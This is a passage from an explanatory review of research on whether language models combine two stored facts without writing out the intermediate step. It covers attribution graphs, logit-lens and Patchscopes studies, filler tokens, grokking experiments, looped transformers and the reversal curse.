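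| Invented first fact, familiar second (Balesni and colleagues) | Design of the experiment | Familiar items | About 20% |
| Unusual real questions (Greenblatt) | Unlikely pairings | Familiar items | Up to 60% |

In every clear success, the model already knew the bridge entity well, and in both experiments with entirely new bridge entities, models performed at chance. This pattern counts against the idea that a fact becomes available for any inference as soon as a model learns it. But it is consistent with both the common-format and the mismatch views if a model develops a reusable code for an item only as the item becomes familiar.

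Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. The year 1984 appears in an enormous number of documents, yet the best models of 2024 could hardly ever use a year as a bridge entity. They may have had less practice retrieving a prizewinner from a year than an anthem from a country. Years may also be harder to represent precisely, since 1984 and 1985 are much more alike than France and Japan, and a slightly inaccurate representation would retrieve the wrong laureate.

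In the two experiments where models scored at chance, the bridge entity and the second fact were both new to the models, whereas the successful experiments used ones they already knew. So it isn't clear whether the models lacked a usable representation of Hay or had stored Hay's birthplace where a silent lookup couldn't reach it. Teaching a model a new fact about a familiar person, then asking for it through another new fact, would help distinguish these explanations. If the model could answer, the unfamiliar bridge entity would be the likely cause of the failure with Russ and Hay. If it couldn't, the cause would be how models store a newly learned second fact.

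## What happens inside a model that answers a two-hop question

A wrong answer about Russ's spouse doesn't show which step failed. Researchers have learned more by looking inside models as they answer questions about familiar things, which models often get right. The researchers want to know whether and at what point a code for the bridge entity appears, and whether the answer depends on it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the best-known example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The bridge entity, Texas, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

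### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, built from 30 million artificial neurons called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable concept, which the researchers identify from the texts that activate the feature. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. They then discard the weak connections, group related features by hand and draw the result as a diagram called an attribution graph.

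In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas. In parallel, the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital, without specifying which. Together, the two groups raise the probability of "Austin". The second step thus seems more like combining two separate influences, one favouring words related to Texas and the other favouring names of capitals, than like looking up the capital in a stored record about Texas.

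The graph also contains a shortcut, a direct connection from Dallas to the features for saying "Austin" that bypasses Texas. It operates in the same forward pass as the two-step route. Dallas and Austin must appear together in many documents, so the model had ample opportunity to learn it.

Because the graph describes the substitute network, the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

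The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. In the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". Other replacements required a stronger intervention when the new item was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such items fit less naturally into the circuit. If so, the part of the network that maps a place to its capital responds more readily to codes for states than to codes for other places, which makes it less general than the common-format view implies.

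Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, treats this as a serious omission. The Dallas graph therefore doesn't explain why the final position reads from "Dallas".

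The two-step route also appears outside Claude. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping of features, reports that Arora and others found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model retrieves the state and then its capital. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the Dallas prompt with Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model, but its graphs also hold attention fixed.

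### Reading the bridge entity with the logit lens

An attribution graph requires a second network that is expensive to train. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, requires only the model itself. It applies the model's output step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. For a bridge entity *b* and the vector *x* at layer *ℓ*, it gives

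$$R^{\ell}(b) = \log\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\big)_b$$

The table *W*ᵤ holds an output direction for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The subscript *b* refers to the first token of the entity's name.

Suppose that vectors have two entries and the vocabulary has three words, with output directions (0.5, 1.5) for "Texas", (1, 0.5) for "Austin" and (0.5, 0) for "river". If we leave out the normalisation, a middle-layer vector of (1, 2) gives scores of 3.5, 2 and 0.5, or probabilities of 79%, 18% and 4%. If later layers change the vector to (3, 1), the probabilities become 35%, 57% and 8%. The lens would show "Texas" as the most likely word in the middle layer and "Austin" later, as expected if the model worked in two steps.

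The lens decodes every layer's representations as if they came from the last layer, so it can miss an entity that early layers encode differently. It also identifies an entity only by the first token of its name, which Stevie Wonder probably shares with every other Stevie.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues applied the lens to 45,595 two-hop prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They measured *R* for his name at the end of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'", then compared it with the value after changing the song to "Thriller" or "the singer" to "a plagiarist". If the model ignored the description, the original wording would give the higher value half the time.

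Testing the second lookup was harder. The researchers nudged the vector in the direction that most increased *R*:

$$\hat{x}^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \alpha\,\nabla R^{\ell}(b)$$

They checked whether the model's predictions then moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is again 50%. The table gives the results at the best layer for three sizes of Llama-2.

| Model | Bridge stronger than with another item | Bridge stronger than with another relation | Stronger bridge moves the answer the right way |
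|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

Larger models recalled the bridge entity more reliably but were no better at using it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the compositionality gap didn't shrink as models grew. The evidence for the second lookup is even weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the test counts only the direction of change, so a nudge that barely moves the answer counts as much as one that corrects it.

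In the 7B model, both tests succeeded for at most 46% of prompts when the researchers changed the item and 38% when they changed the relation, against a chance level of 25%. If the two tests succeeded independently, the rates would be about 45% (0.71 × 0.64) and 40% (0.63 × 0.64). So the model was apparently no more likely to use Stevie Wonder when the description had led it to recall him.

These averages combine question types with very different results. For the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests more than 64% of the time. Questions about the national anthem of a country that the prompt described without naming passed that often at all three model sizes. Countries were also the bridge entities for which the best models of 2024 scored above 80% on filtered questions, so results from two quite different methods indicate that silent combination works when the bridge entity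 is a country.

### Resolved too late

The ordering problem might explain the weak second lookup, if models identify the bridge entity too late to look up the next fact. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in six Llama and Pythia models. They first removed questions that a model could answer without the named item or without the first relation. They then compared the remaining questions that a model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

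The researchers used Patchscopes instead of the logit lens. In this method, the model generates text describing its own vectors. The researchers copy a vector from the two-hop prompt into a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation") and ends with a placeholder. The vector replaces the placeholder, and the model continues the list. If it writes "John Lennon", the vector contained enough information to identify him. Patchscopes works for names of several tokens and can read vectors from early layers, where the logit lens does poorly.

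The bridge entity usually became readable at the end of its description, and the answer became readable later, at the end of the prompt. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5. When it failed, these averages rose to 11.9 and 17.2. The delay fits the proposed cause, but it wasn't consistent across models. In two of the six, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes, and in another the difference was only 0.2 layers.

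Biran and colleagues then tried to repair the failures. They recorded a vector at a late layer, ran the same prompt again and put that vector into the same position at an earlier layer. This method, called back-patching, lets the network process information it has already computed through more layers. They tried many combinations of source and target layer, and counted a question as repaired if any combination produced the right answer.

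| Model | Failures repaired at the end of the description | Failures repaired at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

The scoring is very generous, because one successful pair of layers is enough for a question to count as solved. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later source and an earlier target. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed for 39% of questions. Real attempts on the same question aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't show that luck produced the results, but it does mean that the success rates are upper limits. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which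 layers to choose.

The pattern of successes is better evidence than the rates. At the end of the prompt, back-patching worked best when it moved a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones, which left many layers to use it. Chance successes wouldn't favour that direction so clearly. But at the end of the description, the best source layers were low ones, so those repairs mostly repeated work on the first fact and did not move a bridge entity that had formed too deep in the network.

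Successful back-patching also suggests that the mismatch between layers is only partial, since an early layer couldn't use a vector from a late one if their codes were completely incompatible. But the late vector may contain more than the bridge entity. In 33% to 65% of the failures, Patchscopes could still decode the right answer at the end of the prompt, so back-patching may sometimes have amplified an answer that was already there.

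### When the answer appears before the bridge

In Biran and colleagues' account, the network finishes one lookup before it begins the next, so the bridge entity should become readable at a lower layer than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on questions with two to four hops, using Patchscopes on Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J. They found the layer at which the first bridge entity became readable at the last token of the chain's starting item, and compared it with the layer at which the answer became readable at the end of the question. The results for Llama 3 on questions it answered correctly were as follows.

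| Hops | Average first layer, bridge | Average first layer, answer | Questions with both readable | Answer readable first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 116 | 70% |

With four hops, the intermediate results and the answer usually appear in the reverse of the order a step-by-step procedure would produce. With two hops, the answer came before the intermediate result in more than a third of individual cases. Liu and colleagues write that they saw no inversion in two-hop questions, but this is true only of the averages.

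This is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence in which the model finds the bridge entity before the answer. Through attention, a vector at the end of the question at layer 4 can draw only on what earlier positions had computed by layer 3, so an answer readable at layer 4 can't have come from a bridge entity that forms at layer 6. Either the bridge entity was present earlier in a form that Patchscopes couldn't read, or the model reached the answer without it.

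Some of the early answers may be noise. When a vector from a low layer contains little information, Patchscopes tends to produce common names, such as those of countries, and these sometimes match the right answer by chance. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing the 90% of outputs least related to the question. The inversion for four-hop questions in Llama 3 remained, but under one version of this filter the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity still came well before the answer on average, even with four hops.

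Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by distinguishing two ways of recalling a fact. A model can add facts about an item from layer to layer at the item's own position. It can also guess at the end of the question, where the surrounding words already narrow down what kind of answer is likely. They describe the final probability of an answer *e* to a question *q* as a sum over possible routes *π*:

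$$P(e \mid q) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid q)\,P(e \mid \pi, q)$$

A model can reach the answer to a two-hop question through the bridge entities or directly. The formula is a way of organising the evidence, since the researchers didn't measure the probability of each route.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the early guess matters. They replaced vectors at particular positions and layers with versions from a run in which noise had corrupted the named item, and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing vectors at low layers near the end of the question lowered this probability more than replacing them at the named item. In Llama 3, the stronger model, it lowered the probability much less. The researchers compare the early guess to an intuition that biases the final choice, and find that weaker models depend on it more, especially in longer chains.

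Taking one hop after another is therefore the most common route in two-hop questions, but the network doesn't have to work this way. This agrees with the Dallas graph, in which a two-step route and a direct one contribute to the same answer. It also means that the first layer at which an answer is readable is a poor measure of when the lookup happened. If an answer can appear at layer 4 as a guess and at layer 14 as the result of a lookup, averaging the two layers doesn't show when the lookup happened with much accuracy, which weakens any diagnosis based on a delay of two or three layers.

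### More positions to work in

A model can also run short of positions to compute in. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots after the question, can supply more. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and others found that dots in place of a chain of thought did not help commercial models. Filler did help the models that Greenblatt tested more recently, but he couldn't look inside them. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks found the same effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and examined what the models compute at the filler positions.

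One task asks for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, so the bridge entity is Chandigarh. With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy on such questions rose from 61% to 70%, and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. On systems of equations with made-up variables, which require no fact retrieval, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the computation at those positions can't use text that comes later.

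The filler positions relay information from the question to the position that produces the answer. In DeepSeek's 40th layer, the answer position devotes up to 15.8% of its attention to the question when there is no filler. With filler, this falls to 3% or 4%, while the filler receives 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The filler positions attend to the question and to one another.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what passes through this relay. A model asked to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon has to retrieve 74 and 6 and then sum them. On such questions, the first number was most readable at the first few dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the upper layers just before the answer. Without dots, the two numbers were only faintly readable and not clearly separated. When DeepSeek got the sum wrong even with the dots, both numbers were usually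 still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had usually recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

For questions like the one about Haryana, the researchers added up the lens's readings across all filler positions and the upper half of the layers. When the model answered correctly, the bridge entity's name was among the top two words 67% of the time in DeepSeek and 62% in Kimi. They counted matches in English or Chinese because both models often represent such names in Chinese even when the question is in English.

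In the equation task, the intermediate values formed in the same order from lower to upper layers with or without filler dots, and the dots only spread them over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead became readable just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore gives the model more positions to compute in but no extra layers, so it does not work like a written chain of thought.

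### Does the model use the bridge entity?

A bridge entity may be readable for reasons unrelated to the answer. After the words "the singer of 'Superstition'", a writer might continue with "Stevie Wonder". The logit lens finds what the model is disposed to output next, so it could detect his name at that point even if no later step used it. Some of Yang and colleagues' evidence is open to this objection. In the 7B model, changing the song strengthened the bridge entity most often at the last layer. No later layer can use that vector, so its contents can't influence the answer.

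Biran and colleagues also compared the questions that models got right with those they got wrong. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes could read the bridge entity at the end of its description in 46% of the questions in each group. In two of the other models, the rates for the two groups were within three percentage points of each other. A readable bridge entity is therefore a poor predictor of a right answer. One would expect this if the bridge entity were a by-product, but also if the model often forms the right bridge entity and fails to use it.

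Only an intervention can separate these possibilities, and some do so better than others. Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the end of the description to the end of the prompt, across seven neighbouring layers at a time. Using this block and two ways of reading the vectors, they detected important information moving between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. But the block stops everything that passes between those positions, so it could also break a memorised direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono.

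Brauer and colleagues used a more selective method. At each position, a transformer stores keys and values that later positions can read through attention. The researchers copied these from the filler positions of one question, the donor, into another question that differed in a single fact. In the two-fact task with 50 dots, copying the whole filler region moved the donor's answer up 70 places in the model's ranking, from 88th to 18th. Copying only the 12 positions where the logit lens had been able to read the first number moved it up 65 places, while copying the other 41 moved it up only 12. The readable positions were thus largely the ones that affected the answer, which is hard to explain if readability is a by-product.

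In that task, however, the model retrieves the two numbers in parallel and doesn't need either one to look up the other. The equation task is closer to a two-hop question because the model must compute one value before the next. There, transplants between 409 pairs of questions raised the donor's answer from 236th to 15th place, but the model gave that answer in only 6% of cases. Far more often, the transplant only made the model's answer wrong. The filler positions clearly matter in such chains, but the model's answer must also depend on information elsewhere.

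Replacing Texas with California is the strongest of these tests for a chain of stored facts. Like the swap of "spider" for "ant" in a later Claude model, it produced the answer that fits the inserted concept, not just a wrong one. The prompt mentions neither California nor Oakland, so the model can't have reached "Sacramento" by a shortcut from the prompt's words. But the California features came from a run in which the model output "Sacramento", so they may already have contained the answer. Lindsey and colleagues reduced that risk by grouping the features for California separately from those for outputting "Sacramento", and by choosing the groups before they measured any effects.

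However, the researchers chose the strength of the inserted code. A successful swap shows that a sufficiently strong code for a state can determine which capital the model gives, but not how much the code for Texas contributes at its normal strength, when the direct route from Dallas is also operating. In some cases, the model may not need the bridge entity at all. Liu and colleagues cite work by Yunzhi Yao and others in which models still answered certain multi-hop questions after the researchers had removed the models' knowledge of the first fact. A model with two routes could switch its answer to Sacramento when the code for California is inserted, yet it might still get from Dallas to Austin with no code for Texas.

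## How training decides whether separately learned facts connect

Replacing Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California shows that Claude can use a representation of a state, but nobody outside Anthropic can check which documents taught it to do this. When researchers train a small transformer from scratch, they know every fact it has seen and every question that required it to combine two of them. They can change one part of the training and see whether the model begins to combine separate facts.

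### Practice with the second fact

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts linking it to other entities at random, for a total of 40,000 facts. Every entity and relation was a single arbitrary token, so no name could reveal an answer. An eight-layer transformer learned all 40,000 facts individually and also trained on two-hop questions built from only 95% of them. Below, "practised" facts are the 95% that could appear in two-hop training questions, and "unpractised" facts are the 5% that appeared only by themselves.

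After about 14,000 training steps, the model was more than 99% accurate on its training data but had never got more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions right, even when both facts were practised. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and that score rose to nearly 100%. This is an example of grokking, in which a model improves long after it has memorised its training data. When both facts were unpractised, the model still scored zero after two million steps. Larger models needed fewer steps but succeeded and failed on the same kinds of question.

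The amount the network has to store may explain the delay. The main experiment had 7.2 two-hop training questions for each practised fact, or about 274,000. Memorising those answers and the 40,000 facts takes about 314,000 entries, while combining facts takes at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. The network memorises first, but training includes weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that needs less storage. As this explanation predicts, stronger weight decay made the improvement come earlier. So did more two-hop questions per fact, and with 18 per fact the model scored 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Enlarging the whole dataset at a fixed ratio did not make the improvement come earlier.

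Real data can have a much lower ratio. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of two-hop questions based on Wikipedia. At that ratio, the invented world would have 19,000 two-hop training questions, with about 15,000 different facts used as the second hop. Memorising would take 59,000 entries and combining 55,000, so weight decay would do little to move the network from memorising to combining.

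#### Why the upper layers need their own copy

The second copy also explains why the model fails with unpractised facts. The lower layers learn where Hay was born, but when a question refers to Hay only as Russ's spouse, the code for Hay doesn't appear until the fifth of the eight layers. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of Hay's birthplace.

Training creates a copy of a fact in the upper layers only if the copy reduces training error. If one training question asks where Mercer's sister was born, and the sister is Hay, the upper layers can reduce the error by storing Hay's birthplace, Showing. That copy then works for Russ too. If Hay's birthplace appears in training only as a single fact, the lower layers already produce the right answer. A copy in the upper layers would not reduce the error further, and weight decay tends to remove it.

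Wang and colleagues tracked this circuit as it formed during training. They replaced the vector at the first relation with one from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. When the model had only just memorised its training data, they could already decode the bridge entity from that vector with the logit lens, but replacing the vector hardly affected the answer. The effect of replacing it grew as the model improved on new questions.

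The same kind of transformer handled unpractised facts well when it compared two people's ages. It can look up both ages at once in the lower layers and compare them in the upper ones, so neither fact needs a second copy. This is good evidence that the trouble comes from having to do one lookup after another, not simply from a lack of practice. In a harder version, the researchers withheld some people's ages and gave the model only comparisons between them and people whose ages it knew. The model answered 99.3% of the new comparisons correctly and inferred most of the missing ages, much as GPT-3.5 worked out the location of City 50337.

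### Running the same layers twice

Zhang and colleagues used the same invented world but also tested questions that paired a practised fact with an unpractised one. Their ordinary eight-layer transformer learned to answer these questions when the first fact was unpractised, but not when the second was, even after 3.5 million training steps.

To test whether Hay has the same code whichever fact produces it, they first had to find where the model represents the bridge entity. At the position of the first relation, the logit lens gave the bridge entity a high probability by layer 5. At the position of the second relation, the probability of that relation's own token began to fall at layer 6, while the answer's probability rose. They therefore took the layer-5 vector at the first relation as the bridge entity's code and swapped these vectors in the test. Codes from practised facts became interchangeable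 first, and codes from unpractised facts later. The model's scores rose in the same order, first on questions whose first fact was practised and then on those whose first fact was unpractised.

The lower layers therefore worked, and the failure occurred in the layers above them. When the researchers stopped layers 6 to 8 from attending to the entity in a single-fact question, accuracy fell only slightly, but it fell almost to zero when they stopped the same layers from attending to the bridge entity in a two-hop question. Learning a single fact therefore doesn't train the upper layers to retrieve it as the second step of a two-hop question.

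If this diagnosis is right, training the upper layers to do that job should be enough. Zhang and colleagues fed the model's own layer-5 codes for an entity and a relation into layer 6, with the correct answer as the target. They did this for the unpractised facts, without showing the model any new two-hop questions. This substantially improved scores that had been close to zero, and took only 7,750 more training steps. However, the method requires knowing where the codes are and adds a separate stage of training.

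Their preferred solution is a looped architecture, in which the top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four. If *F* stands for those four layers, the network computes

$$x^{(4)} = F(x^{(0)}), \qquad x^{(8)} = F(x^{(4)})$$

During training on single facts, *F* learns to retrieve Showing from the code for the word "Hay". During a two-hop question, the first pass produces a code for Hay, and the second pass runs that code through the same weights. The lookup works only if this code resembles the one the word itself produces, so training makes the two codes more similar. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights this way helped with unpractised facts, but only slowly.

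Zhang and colleagues compared the layer-5 code for an inferred bridge entity with the layer-1 code for the same entity when it appears as a word. The cosine similarity was −0.003 in the ordinary model, about the same as for two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space, and 0.81 in the looped model. For small transformers, this is the most direct support yet for the idea that an entity has incompatible codes when it is the answer to one fact and when it is the starting point for the next.

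The table gives accuracy on new questions. The ordinary model's scores are for invented facts, and the looped models are based on GPT-2 or Llama.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped GPT, invented facts | Looped Llama, invented facts | Looped GPT, real facts | Looped Llama, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | About 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
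| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near 0 | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near 0 | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

The size of the gain is uncertain. An appendix to the same paper reports that a looped GPT model scored 80% on questions with an unpractised first fact and 60% on questions with two unpractised facts, instead of 97% and 84%. Looped models with more layers did better, so depth may account for the difference. A looped model with four layers correctly answered only 10% of the questions with two unpractised facts.

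To separate the loop's contributions, the researchers kept the ordinary architecture but trained the upper four layers directly on the input codes of all the single facts. The model then scored nearly 100% when only the second fact was unpractised, which suggests that the upper layers had previously lacked access to that fact. But it scored only 6% when the first fact was unpractised, down from over 80%, apparently because the extra training stopped unpractised first facts from producing a code that the upper layers could use. To answer a two-hop question, the model therefore needs both a consistent code for Hay and upper layers that can use it.

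#### How far the loop carries to real facts

The real facts come from Wikidata5M, a large database with accompanying text. Zhang and colleagues picked 100 people with many links to and from other entries, then added everything directly connected to them. This gave 16,184 facts, which they wrote as sentences. They limited how often any answer could occur for a given pair of relations, so a model couldn't score well by always giving the most common answer.

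These results show that the method works on more than meaningless tokens, but the test is still far from ordinary training. The researchers chose an unusually dense part of the database because most real collections have too few two-hop questions per fact, and they again trained on 7.2 per practised fact. They also report no score for an ordinary transformer on the same real facts. Some of the 79% and 74% could come from local rules that don't exist in a random world, such as guessing a person's country from a relative's. However, they cite 2025 work in which Abramov and others raised this ratio to 6.25 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and an ordinary transformer still failed on pairs of unpractised facts, so real facts don't remove the difficulty by themselves.

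A loop lets the network look up a second fact without writing out the bridge entity, but writing it out still works better when training includes that step. Zhang and colleagues cite nearly 100% accuracy on questions that combine two unpractised facts, for models trained on written steps in the same invented world.

### One person in two roles

The reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and others named in 2023, involves only one fact. A model that learns "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" learns only to produce Mary Stone as an answer, but to say who her husband is, it has to start from her. Two-hop questions also require the model to start from something it learned to produce as an answer, in this case the bridge entity.

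Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that transformers fail to bind an entity's two roles into one concept. They trained models on six pairs of opposite relations, such as "wife of" and "husband of". The training data included both directions of every fact for one group of entities but only one direction for another group, and they tested the models on the missing direction.

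The researchers first gave each entity a single learned vector in place of a name, and ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts. Their mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. The researchers then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, regardless of how many layers the model had or whether it used the same table of word vectors for input and output. A shared table may not help because no single entry represents the whole entity. The network has to combine two tokens to represent the entity when it reads a name, and choose the tokens one at a time when it writes a name.

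Wang and Sun attribute the failure partly to this inconsistency, and partly to what they call entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs the code for another. Suppose that *a* and *b* are the codes for two people with similar names, and that *α* and *β* are the hidden activations from which a layer builds those codes. If *g* is the gradient of the training error for each code and *η* is the step size, a training step changes the first code by

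$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2 g_a - \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,g_b$$

The last term is the intrusion. If *α* = (1, 1, 0) and *β* = (0, 1, 1), then ‖*α*‖² is 2 and *α*·*β* is 1, so the correction meant for the second person enters the first person's code at half the strength of the first person's own correction. The overlap comes from their names, so it isn't evidence that the two people have anything in common.

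To test the role of inconsistency, they trained a network to predict the code for the next entity instead of the tokens of its name, following Yann LeCun's JEPA design. The network could then reverse facts it had seen in only one direction. It did worse with more layers and with more people sharing each name, as expected from entanglement, and some deeper versions scored close to zero when 20 people shared each token. Adding a memory layer that keeps the entities' codes separate improved the results considerably. The same layer did not help an ordinary transformer that predicted tokens, so inconsistency seems to be the main obstacle.

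This is strong evidence that a shared code can make an otherwise impossible inference easy, but Wang and Sun supplied much of the solution themselves. They had to know where in the network the codes would form, and their memory layer relied on each name having exactly one owner and each entity exactly one name. They acknowledge both limitations. Their work does not show how general training on ordinary text might produce a consistent code.

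### How new facts become usable in a trained model

A model can memorise a fact in a form that only lets it repeat the original text. An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2023, trained models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people until they reproduced the details with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of these people. Their accuracy on questions about the other half was close to zero, even when they had seen each biography 1,350 times. Varying the biographies during the original training largely solved the problem. Balesni and colleagues wrote each of their invented facts in 30 ways, so a lack of variety can't explain why Llama failed to connect Russ with Showing.

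*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) explains this mathematically for a much simpler network. Fine-tuning has to cover enough of the patterns in which the original text expressed each relation, though it doesn't have to revisit every stored fact. If it covers too few, the model can fail to retrieve a fact stored in its weights when a question comes in a new format. Extraction is easier when the original training included more versions of each fact and harder when there are more patterns to cover.

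Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how a large model combines a new fact with one it already knows. Their main experiments used a late training checkpoint of OLMo 7B. They taught it facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. They also tested questions in which the new fact comes second, which Balesni and colleagues had left out. For example, after learning that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

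To find where the model had stored what it needed, they restored the original weights everywhere except in one component *C*, such as an attention head or a feed-forward part. They then measured how much the fine-tuned weights in *C* alone raised a score *R*, such as the log-probability of the right answer:

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

They estimated these differences with a faster linear approximation. When the new fact came first, the important changes were at the person's name, in the feed-forward parts of the early and middle layers. When it came second, those changes were at the end of the question, in the late layers. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, another study of fine-tuned facts, likewise found one route at the entity's own tokens and another at the final token, and either was sometimes enough on its own.

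Feng and colleagues tested these locations by freezing some of OLMo's 32 layers during fine-tuning. They measured the right answer's rank among the possible answers, where 0 is best and chance is about 9.5.

| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | Rank when the new fact comes first | Rank when the new fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
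| All (no new learning) | 9.3 | 9.5 |

OLMo recalled the new facts perfectly whether the researchers froze the early layers, the late layers or none. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently stored the facts in both the early and late layers, but each set of layers supported a different use of them. This also casts doubt on how much we can infer from Balesni and colleagues' failed attempt to put facts in the right order across Llama's layers. They stored the second facts in roughly the middle 12 of its 32 layers, but if Llama works like OLMo, a second fact needs to be in the last eight.

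#### Learning to read earlier facts

Feng and colleagues propose that a model develops the mechanisms for using new facts when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Suppose a model has learned which city someone lives in and is then trained on a statement of which language people speak there. It can memorise the statement, or it can learn to retrieve the city and look up the language. If it learns the second method, that method will also work for people it learns about later.

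This predicts that the order of the training data matters. The researchers invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned an animal to each city. If John Doe daxes Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wugs the tiger. OLMo could later infer the animals for new people if it was trained on the dax facts before their consequences, or on both mixed together. It did much worse when it was trained on all the consequences first, although it had learned the training statements just as well. The same experiments on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B supported the general pattern.

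They also transferred the new ability from one copy of the model to another. They took the change in the weights from learning the consequences, after the model already knew the dax facts, and added it to a copy that had learned a different city for each person:

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + \left(W_{F,\mathrm{Impl}} - W_F\right)$$

Here *F* stands for the original facts, *F′* for the changed facts and Impl for the consequences of the original facts. Grafting the weight change onto the copy improved the average rank of the animals that fitted the changed cities from 9.1 to 1.1. A weight change from learning the consequences without the facts improved it only to 8.4. If the first weight change had contained only memorised answers, the copy would have given the animals that fitted the original cities. The graft also carried over some of the original answers, so the model had both learned a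 general method and memorised answers.

In this experiment, the new people always appeared in the first fact, and training had already covered the step from each city to its animal. The result therefore agrees with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose small transformers could also combine new first facts with second steps covered in training. Feng and colleagues explain how a reader for cities can develop, but their experiment doesn't show that the same reader would work for a new city.

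### Finding a path in one step

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that a network may not need to make one lookup after another, although all these explanations assume that it does. They trained models on a star-shaped graph, with many separate branches of equal length leading out from a central node. Some training examples gave only a single link between two neighbouring nodes. Others gave the node at the end of a branch and asked for the path to it from the centre. The researchers trained the models on the paths for some branches and tested them on the rest.

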